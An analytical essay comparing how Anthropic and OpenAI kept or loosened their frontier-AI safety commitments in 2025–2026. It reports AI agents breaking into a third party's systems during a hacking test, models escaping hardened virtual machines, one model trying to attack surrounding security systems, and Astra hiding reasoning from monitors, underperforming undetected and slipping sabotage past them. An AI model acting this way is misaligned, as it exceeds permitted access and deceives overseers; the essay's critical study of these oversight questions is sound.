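Anthropic issued version 2.2 to make a single change, to the ASL-3 security standard it was about to need. The standard is supposed to stop most attackers, including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, from stealing a model's weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from that group were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. Version 2.2 excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated" one.

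Anthropic's amended footnote counts an insider as sophisticated if that person has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. Among insiders, the standard now covers only "basic" ones, who have no such access. So ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand the employees best placed to steal the weights, even if they had no unusual skills.

Anthropic made the change about a week before releasing the first model to which it applied the standard. In its version history, it called this a minor revision and gave no reason. The main text of the policy does explain the exclusion of some other attackers (state programmes that target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources). Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. That reasoning makes sense for a government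 with its own weapons laboratories, but much less for an employee, who could sell or leak the weights to somebody the model would help a great deal.

The obvious suspicion is that Anthropic could not meet the wider standard in time and wanted to release Opus 4. The timing supports this but doesn't prove it. A more charitable explanation is that the old wording promised more than Anthropic intended. It is very hard to defend against people whose jobs require access to the weights.

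The company offered little in exchange. It said in the footnote that it was "committed to further enhancing these protections" as it prepared for higher security levels, but it named no measure or date. The next security level was ASL-4, which it had not defined and later abandoned.

Anthropic's earlier plans were more concrete. In October 2024, it described the ASL-3 security it intended to build, including an end to standing high-privilege access to weights, a rule that several people must authorise access, and simulated attacks by insiders. Some of these measures would hinder the employees whom the footnote excludes. But Anthropic called the plans non-binding. It said that many of the controls were already in place, but outsiders can't tell which. The weights may therefore have been just as safe after the edit as before it, though Anthropic had stopped promising that they would be.

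### The affirmative case on misalignment

In one case, Anthropic wrote down a demanding requirement before it had a model that needed it. A model would reach AI R&D-4, the lower of the two research thresholds, once it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. For such a model, Anthropic required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case" about misalignment, meaning the model's possible pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. The company would have to identify the most immediate misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level, using evidence about the model's abilities, alignment and safeguards.

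An affirmative case requires more than an ordinary safety test because the company has to argue that the model is safe enough, not just report that it found nothing alarming. Anthropic listed the affirmative case among its required safeguards, and said in the same policy that it would restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it had met the requirements for ASL-3.

The weak point was the AI R&D-4 threshold that triggered the requirements. With Claude Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed it, and thought the judgements involved were more subjective than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, it therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. On 10 February 2026 it published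 the external version of the report on Opus 4.6, along with its judgement that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The promise to write sabotage reports applied sooner than the old rule and didn't depend on a judgement that Anthropic no longer trusted. But as the company described it, the promise was weaker in one respect, because it didn't commit Anthropic to holding back a model whose report came out badly.

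Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed the requirement for an affirmative case at AI R&D-4 and introduced Risk Reports. It also described the research threshold differently, as the point at which AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. This looks like a higher bar than automating an entry-level job, although the two measure different things.

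A sceptic could say that Anthropic dropped the requirement just as it was running out of reasons not to meet it, and what the company had written about the threshold two weeks earlier gives this some support. But Anthropic had just produced much the same kind of analysis for a model that it judged didn't require it, which would be odd if it wanted to avoid the work. The February change mainly removed the obligation to reach an acceptable result. That obligation mattered more than the obligation to write the analysis, because an unacceptable result could have stopped a model.

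### OpenAI's Critical level in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) did not list the safeguards that a model at Critical, the highest risk level, would need, but it limited the risk that could remain once the safeguards were working. OpenAI would continue developing a model only if the remaining risk was "high" or lower, and would deploy it only if that risk was "medium" or lower. OpenAI had to start preparing when it forecast that a model would become Critical. It also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not start Critical-level tasks unless somebody explicitly told it to. Research that improved safety could continue throughout.

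OpenAI included a worked example that was quite close to what happened later. In the example, its staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training the model until its mitigations are sufficient, and an outside audit confirms this before development continues, provided that OpenAI can find competent auditors.

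OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels, along with the ceilings. At the Critical level, the company required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, during development as well as at release, but it did not say what those safeguards were. In each of the three areas it tracked (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), OpenAI was to halt further development at Critical until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

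OpenAI left the safeguards to be specified later and ordered a halt until then. This is a better way to handle undefined safeguards than Anthropic's, because a company that has to stop work when it reaches an unwritten rule has a strong reason to write the rule early. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a deadline for describing the ASL-4 safeguards but was less direct about what would happen if the deadline passed.

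It is less clear whether the 2025 version was stronger overall. A model could reach Critical in cybersecurity more easily, because it now had to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" rather than in all software projects, as the 2023 version had required. But "sufficiently" is vaguer than a ceiling on a four-step scale, and OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient, after advice from an internal safety group. Outside checks also became more conditional. OpenAI said in 2023 that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations, but in 2025 it said it would work with outside evaluators if it judged that a model warranted deeper testing and if such testing was available and feasible.

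The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the new attention to misaligned models inside the company and considers it much better than the single sentence on alignment in 2023. It mainly complains that OpenAI hardly says how confident it must be that its safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the safeguards but is less fair to the plain instruction to halt.

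### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

OpenAI left the safeguards for its Critical risk tier undefined for nearly sixteen months. Then, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into a third party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data. Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was not involved, but on the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded from its own tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical tier in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

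People often speak of a single pause, but OpenAI stopped several different things for different lengths of time:

- After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This included some training of Astra.
- From 7 August, it stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Many of these jobs were still waiting on 18 August.
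- It held back its larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the large frontier run on 28 August.
- It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

Other work continued. Astra training and evaluations that met the new controls could go ahead, and OpenAI used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour before attempting the largest one. It prioritised moving safety and alignment work to the new environments.

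OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the safeguards the company was building in the meantime. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any job that ran code written by a model, and designed its network so that one break-in would not be enough to reach the internet. It also expanded its monitoring, with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

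Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns, and notes that Anthropic had withdrawn its pause commitment six months earlier.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed its own instruction to halt, but it has two good arguments that it did. First, on 7 August it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but it had not found that it was. Second, it announced the new controls the same day, so it had arguably specified the safeguards and could continue any work that met them.

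I don't find the second argument fully convincing.

The announcement listed kinds of control, such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access, but set no standard for them to meet. On 18 August OpenAI said it had "defined and started implementing" requirements. On 1 September it published its account of what Critical capabilities require and designated Astra as Critical. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI settled the standard before continuing the work or while the work was under way. "Altered" is the fairest label, because OpenAI replaced a halt to development with a halt to whatever fell short of controls it was still putting in place.

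The framework also can't be credited with the whole pause, because the two-week stop followed a break-in and OpenAI might have ordered it anyway. The restrictions from 7 August are better evidence of the framework's effect, since OpenAI explicitly tied them to the Critical threshold. OpenAI later wrote in a statement on AI policy that its framework requires it to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, which at least makes it harder for the company to argue in future that the rule is optional.

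### What was in place when Astra came out

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser, which let it run commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also chained together flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, two days after designating it Critical and 27 days after announcing that it could not rule this out.

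By then OpenAI had substantial safeguards in place. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it encrypted saved copies of the model during development, monitored everything Astra did with tools inside and outside the company, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

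Astra's test results were also encouraging. It refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

The weakest part was the monitoring, in which OpenAI had invested heavily. The company found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got certain kinds of sabotage past them. OpenAI points out that these were adversarial tests, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. But Astra's good results are a little harder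 to interpret, because it reveals less of its reasoning and so gives testers less evidence for judging its good behavior.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Astra would have met the 2023 rule. The company would have had to show that the remaining cyber risk was "medium" or lower, but it no longer used that scale. Restricting the dangerous abilities to trusted users might have been enough, since OpenAI listed this as a possible mitigation in 2023.

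OpenAI had expected to update its written framework before reaching the Critical tier, but it had not published the update when it released the model and may not have done so since. On 18 August, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI published early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and was still working on a framework to codify them.

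The guidelines set stricter rules for approving a training run than anything in the 2025 text. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarises them. Before a large reinforcement learning run, the team must write a structured argument that the run is safe, and someone from another team must look for flaws in it and write a dissent. Several senior leaders then review the argument, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. OpenAI said it was still putting these recommendations into practice, so they were not yet a standard that Astra's successors had to meet.

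The safeguards may already have needed strengthening by then. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from 29 September, adds that OpenAI had just announced a pause in training its latest models, after more reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. This could be a late account of the August pause, or it could be a second pause, since OpenAI was still writing about resuming frontier training on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that it had tested its training environment by having its own models attack it, and that they had escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. If any of those weaknesses existed on 28 August, the run that OpenAI restarted that day was less well contained than the company believed.

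OpenAI still did better here than Anthropic did on ASL-4, mainly because OpenAI had a Critical model and put serious safeguards around it, while Anthropic withdrew its promise before having to keep it. OpenAI wrote the rules late, but most of the protection was in place on time. In the table, "force" compares each measure with what the company had previously promised or required.

| Promise | Due point | Delivery | Force |
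|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: define thresholds and warning sign evaluations for ASL-4 | Before training ASL-3 models | Altered: thresholds published; promise of advance evaluations dropped in March 2025 | Weaker: tests chosen later |
| Anthropic: describe the ASL-4 safeguards | Before training or deploying a model that reaches the threshold | Retired in February 2026, never published | No standard to compare |
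| Anthropic: improve protection against insiders | No date | Unverifiable | Weaker: no named measure in place of the excluded cover |
| Anthropic: affirmative case on misalignment | When a model reaches AI R&D-4 | Retired in February 2026, before Anthropic judged that any model had reached it | Obligation to show acceptable risk at that threshold removed |
| Anthropic: sabotage risk reports | For each frontier model clearly beyond Opus 4.5 | Delivered for Opus 4.6 | Earlier trigger than the affirmative case, but no stated consequence |
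| OpenAI: update the framework before any model is Critical | Before 1 September 2026, when it designated Astra | Late: still working on a framework on 28 September | Worded only as an expectation |
| OpenAI: halt development until it specifies Critical safeguards | When a model reaches Critical | Altered: partial pauses while it introduced new controls | Weaker than a full halt, but costly to OpenAI |
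| OpenAI: sufficient safeguards during development and at release | From Critical onwards; release on 3 September 2026 | Delivered at release, on OpenAI's own judgement; sufficiency during development unverifiable | Broad safeguards, with weaker monitoring than OpenAI wanted |

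## What replaced Anthropic's commitment to pause, and is it as strong?

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. Scaling meant making models more capable by any means, whether more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic had to have a safety level's security measures in place before training a model at that level, and the protections against misuse in place before releasing one.

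Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two. It also wrote, in a footnote on classifying models, that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

GovAI quotes one exception, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI could help with the defence. Ordinary commercial competition would fall far short of this.

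### How the commitment had already softened

From version 2.0, in October 2024, through version 2.2, Anthropic still called the RSP a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company could now carry on with interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

The change was reasonable in some ways, because a company that finds another way to protect a dangerous model achieves the rule's purpose. But outsiders have a much better chance of checking whether a company has installed a listed safeguard than whether it is right to call the remaining risk acceptable.

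The exception also widened. According to GovAI, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor or a catastrophe to be imminent. Because AI companies take very different precautions, the new conditions could quite easily be met. Anthropic did promise that, in that case, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

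The pause commitment already depended on what rivals did, well before Anthropic removed it. But the condition was in a footnote, and GovAI thinks that many people took the commitment to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026, and why

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It divided its safety measures into those it would take regardless of what other companies did and more ambitious ones that it recommended for the whole industry but would not commit to alone. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves became one of the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic remained committed to the existing ASL-3 protections, so it mainly gave up promises about future models.

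Anthropic's main reason for replacing the commitment was a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, and if a careful one stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

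Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more weight on two other problems, one of which is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. More than nine months after giving Claude Opus 4 precautionary ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. Karnofsky expects the same uncertainty to last a long time with more dangerous models, and thinks a company that paused during that time would appear to be raising a false alarm.

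The other problem was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state attackers in the time available, short of a pause that might last years. Declaring that a model had reached one of the upper thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

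These two reasons explain the change better than the first. The exception in version 2 already allowed Anthropic to proceed if a rival was about to build something dangerous without protections, so the company did not need a new policy to avoid falling behind. But the exception did not resolve the ambiguous thresholds, and Anthropic would have had to admit that its model was dangerous before using it.

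### What Anthropic offered in exchange

Version 3.0 contains five measures that could make up for the lost commitment:

- Risk Reports, every three to six months. They cover all public models, and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic has to estimate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.
- The Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic said it would try not to weaken a goal merely because it couldn't meet it.
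- Outside review of Risk Reports. Anthropic promised to work towards this as a regular practice, but it required a review only when a report covered a "highly capable" model and left out so much that public readers could not judge the conclusions.
- Matching competitors' better safeguards. If a rival has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.
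- Delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. The first is when Anthropic has a significant lead. The second is when all its close competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, in which case Anthropic must do at least as well before continuing.

"Highly capable" meant that a model had reached the new policy's threshold for automated AI research.

The delay clauses are all that remains of the duty to stop, and they leave a large gap between them. Suppose three companies are close together and one of them is careless, or won't disclose enough for Anthropic to judge. Anthropic then has no significant lead and no strong evidence that every competitor is safe, so neither clause applies. This is roughly the situation people worry about most.

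The burden of proof has also changed. Anthropic used to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Now it must delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, so uncertainty about them favours continuing. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether a clause applies.

In April 2026, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This allows for a pause but doesn't oblige the company to do anything, and "consider" is at the second-lowest level of Zhu's scale. Anthropic described the changes in that revision as mostly clarifications.

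The table compares the last version of the old policy with the first version of the new one.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a threshold, or Anthropic can't rule this out, and the required safeguards aren't ready | For reports, the calendar; for delay, a highly capable model and a finding about competitors | Weaker for stopping, stronger for reporting |
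| Obligation | Not to train or deploy unless safeguards, including interim ones, keep the risk acceptable | To assess the risk and explain any decision to continue; to delay in two situations | Weaker |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and the LTBT if the case rests heavily on risks from competitors | Slightly stronger |
| Disclosure | Key materials on testing and deployment, with sensitive parts removed | Regular reports on overall risk, including some internal models | Stronger |
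| Consequence | Restrictions on deployment and further scaling | None specified outside the two delay situations | Weaker |

### Can a duty to disclose replace a duty to stop?

A Risk Report protects people only if someone who reads it has the power to act and decides to use it, whereas a decision by Anthropic not to train or release a dangerous model protects them without depending on a reader. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could report that its models were highly dangerous, argue that competitors would create much the same danger anyway, and continue once the board and the LTBT had approved. The reports therefore fail the payment-card test, which asks whether a substitute protects about as well against the same risk.

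Karnofsky responds that the pause to which the reports are being compared was never going to happen. He doesn't believe any leading developer would slow down significantly because of a policy like this, and he thinks the company would rewrite the rule once it began to hurt the company. He argues that a company might actually produce reports, and that its staff can write them more honestly if an alarming conclusion doesn't automatically stop the company's work.

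Karnofsky also has some evidence about what made the old policy useful. Anthropic developed unusually strong defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules), and he believes it would not have done so without something very like the RSP. He credits mostly a public, achievable goal that the leadership supported, rather than the threat of a pause. The ASL-4 goals carried the same threat, but they looked so far out of reach that work on them had none of the same urgency. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is defending his own project, so his account should be discounted somewhat, though it includes things that don't flatter the company.

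GovAI, writing from outside the company, reaches a similar conclusion. Of the three options it describes, it prefers that Anthropic drop the commitment, explain why and offer other measures, because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. Anthropic could instead have kept the commitment and actually paused, which the company believed would have left it unable to do safety research. Or it could have kept the commitment and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.

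Anthropic could instead have dropped the general promise to pause but required the board to approve any model above a certain capability level, or guaranteed a minimum of staff and money for its safety goals. GovAI suggests both measures, and neither depends on what competitors do. Anthropic could also have published the reports and the Roadmap while keeping the old commitment until it had to use the exception. Karnofsky grants that this would not obviously have been a mistake, but he thinks staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from.

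Many critics who replied to Karnofsky's explanation saw the promise to stop if the danger passed a certain level as the whole point of the RSP, so they rejected the idea that removing it was just another revision of a living document. One wrote that Anthropic employees had explicitly called the policy a binding commitment in more than a dozen conversations. Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Private conversations are hard to check, but Anthropic also wrote about "binding constraints" and a "public commitment not to train or deploy", and it should have expected people to believe it.

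Losing the pause commitment matters for safety as well as for trust, because a company faces consequences for breaking even a promise it would probably not keep. GovAI expected that releasing a model in defiance of the commitment would have brought scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. It doubts that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. GovAI was less troubled by the loss because it had already thought a pause unlikely.

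How much Anthropic gave up therefore depends mostly on whether it would ever have paused, and nobody can test that now. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 is some evidence against Karnofsky's general prediction. The pause lasted only weeks and followed a break-in, but OpenAI stopped some valuable work because it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky thought that kind of uncertainty would make a pause pointless.

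Disclosure has shown some value too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of the August report and other confidential data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. A promise to pause would not by itself have given the public this second opinion, but the RSP didn't require Anthropic to do anything differently in response.

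The reports are probably more useful than the pause commitment while the risk is low, because the public learns very little from a pause rule that doesn't yet apply. But they are a poor substitute if Anthropic has a dangerous model, inadequate safeguards and a competitor close behind, which is the situation the pause commitment was written for.

### Amodei's reply and the Mythos delay

In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length to nine criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. One was that version 3.0 abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In Mowshowitz's summary (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026), Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, and that it had made many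 sacrifices for safety.

Amodei's best example is Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic first had these models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Amodei thought the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

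No rule in the RSP required this delay. Version 3.0's delay clauses apply to models that could dramatically speed up research, and its table of dangerous capabilities has no entry for hacking. The old policy would not have required the delay either. In 2024, Anthropic had listed cyber operations only as something to keep assessing, and said it would consider releasing models capable of them in phases. It removed even that in February 2026, the month it first had Mythos-class models. The delay is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make a real sacrifice for safety when no commitment requires it.

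But the Mythos delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in a close race, which is the situation it gave as its reason for dropping the pause commitment. According to Amodei, the company was several months ahead. That is when a company has the least to lose by waiting and when the collective action argument is weakest. By October, according to Constantin, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If that model had existed in March, the decision to delay would have been much harder.

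Mythos also can't show that Anthropic would stop developing a model, because the company held back only the general release. It is also unclear how much of the decision was about safety. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for each item on his list. Mowshowitz doesn't see any of them as nefarious, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic no real choice. Overall, he thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

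### Calls to slow down and a 14-day wait

Calvin's list also included the large amount of computing power Anthropic uses to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answered that this was ordinary business and came before his public call to slow AI development.

The criticism has some support. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

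In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing or required to delay it if they see signs of trouble. He also announced a small new restriction that Anthropic is adopting as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

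Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a fourteen-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. Fourteen days is indeed very little, but the wait is firmer in one respect than anything in version 3.0, because it has a fixed length and doesn't depend on what competitors do. It is still much narrower than the old commitment, since training and release can continue, and it ends after two weeks whatever Anthropic has learned about the model. Anthropic has not written the wait into the RSP, and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy.

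## Did Anthropic's Risk Reports and outside reviews arrive as promised?

The Risk Reports are the easiest to check of the measures Anthropic offered when it removed the pause commitment, because the company set a schedule for them. It has kept to that schedule so far. It promised much less about outside review. METR has reviewed parts of both reports, but each review came more than two months after the report.

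### The promise in version 3.0

Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Each report had to cover the models public on the day of publication and any riskier internal models. An internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research would automatically count as riskier.

Between reports, if Anthropic released a model that it judged significantly more capable than any in the latest report, it also had to publish a discussion of how the new model changed the analysis. It had to do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model belonged in the next report. A passage in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, would be enough. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic met the 30-day deadline, because Anthropic makes that determination privately.

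Anthropic had to commission an outside review only if a report was heavily redacted and covered a highly capable model. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust could declare a report heavily redacted. But a model counted as highly capable only if Anthropic concluded that it was, so the company could keep its promise without ever commissioning a review.

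The procedure for a compulsory review was fairly demanding. Reviewers would get an almost unredacted report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic would ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers could have no financial interest in the company, and nobody working on the review could be a relative, partner or housemate of an employee. They could publish anything that wasn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic had treated them.

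### How versions 3.1 to 3.4 changed the rules

Anthropic revised the policy four times before publishing its second report. The table compares the text of versions 3.0 and 3.4, and the dates of the changes come from Anthropic's change log.

| Version | Change | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Defined the threshold for automated research by overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Looser than one reading of the old text |
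| 3.2, 29 April | Let the LTBT request a review and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.3, 26 May | Required an update on a new model only if it went well beyond every model Anthropic had publicly analysed anywhere | Looser |
| 3.4, 8 July | Narrowed the threshold for automated research again | Looser |
| 3.4, 8 July | Let a report describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Looser |
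| 3.4, 8 July | Required public notice of every redaction | Tighter, though the February report already gave it |
| 3.4, 8 July | Guaranteed the full report to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance | Looser |
| 3.4, 8 July | Let several reviewers divide a report between them | Slightly looser |

The threshold for automated research determines when outside review is compulsory. Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that speed, one year would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

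The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which slower growth in computing power would have halved the rate of progress, but research done by AI kept it at the old pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would be without AI, yet Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. The company argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in this case the trend might well continue as before. That reasoning makes sense for a threshold about runaway progress, but less sense for deciding when outsiders should check the company's work, since a company that relies on its models for half its progress surely needs checking.

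In May, Anthropic made its weapons threshold easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. The February version covered AI that could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The May version lowered the harm to something comparable with COVID-19, but required that the AI be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. By August, Anthropic thought its models might significantly help the relevant groups but did not meet the new threshold, so they may have been close to the old one or over it. Anthropic had planned to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of its models once they crossed the old threshold.

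Anthropic also made two smaller changes to its promises about the reports. In version 3.0 of the policy, any risk in the policy's table, including weapons, could be a reason to include an internal model in a report. By version 3.4, only misalignment and automated research could be, and Anthropic's summaries of the revisions don't mention the change. The company had also promised that "separate internal reviewers" would look for weaknesses in each draft. It still promises internal feedback, but no longer says the reviewers must be separate from the people who wrote the report.

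The revisions loosened the promise more often than they tightened it, though the LTBT's power to request a review could outweigh several of the other changes if the LTBT used it.

### Two reports on time

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, and version 3.0 of its policy already referred to the report when the policy took effect on the 24th, so there was no gap between the old commitment and the first report. The second report came out on 14 August, 171 days after the policy took effect and ten days before the six-month deadline. The third is due by 14 February 2027.

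The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, exactly 30 days before it was published. The rule that allowed this gap had taken effect a week before 15 July. Anthropic said the rule would make it easier to produce a thorough report without adding last-minute changes. This is reasonable, but if the company waits the full six months to publish its next report, the information in the public's most recent full assessment will by then be seven months old.

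The reports also have substance. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was sceptical of the idea at first and turned out to be wrong. He found that almost all of the 186 pages were meaningfully new, and that Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. His favourable view assumes that the company isn't "silently omitting the worst of it", which a reader of the public version can't check.

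### Eleven months without the bioweapons filters

The most serious disclosure concerned Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from then until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms contractors use to give feedback on the models.

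About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with screening too weak to stop even the less capable kinds of attacker. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the filters and the records of flagged requests, so staff could find a suspicious conversation later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

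After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

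Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. The evidence supports this fairly well, although it depends on how well Sonnet 5 picked out 1,197 transcripts from such a large number. More worryingly, the company also concluded that it probably had other problems of this kind that it didn't know about.

The contractors' platforms caused a second problem. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which was exposed without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

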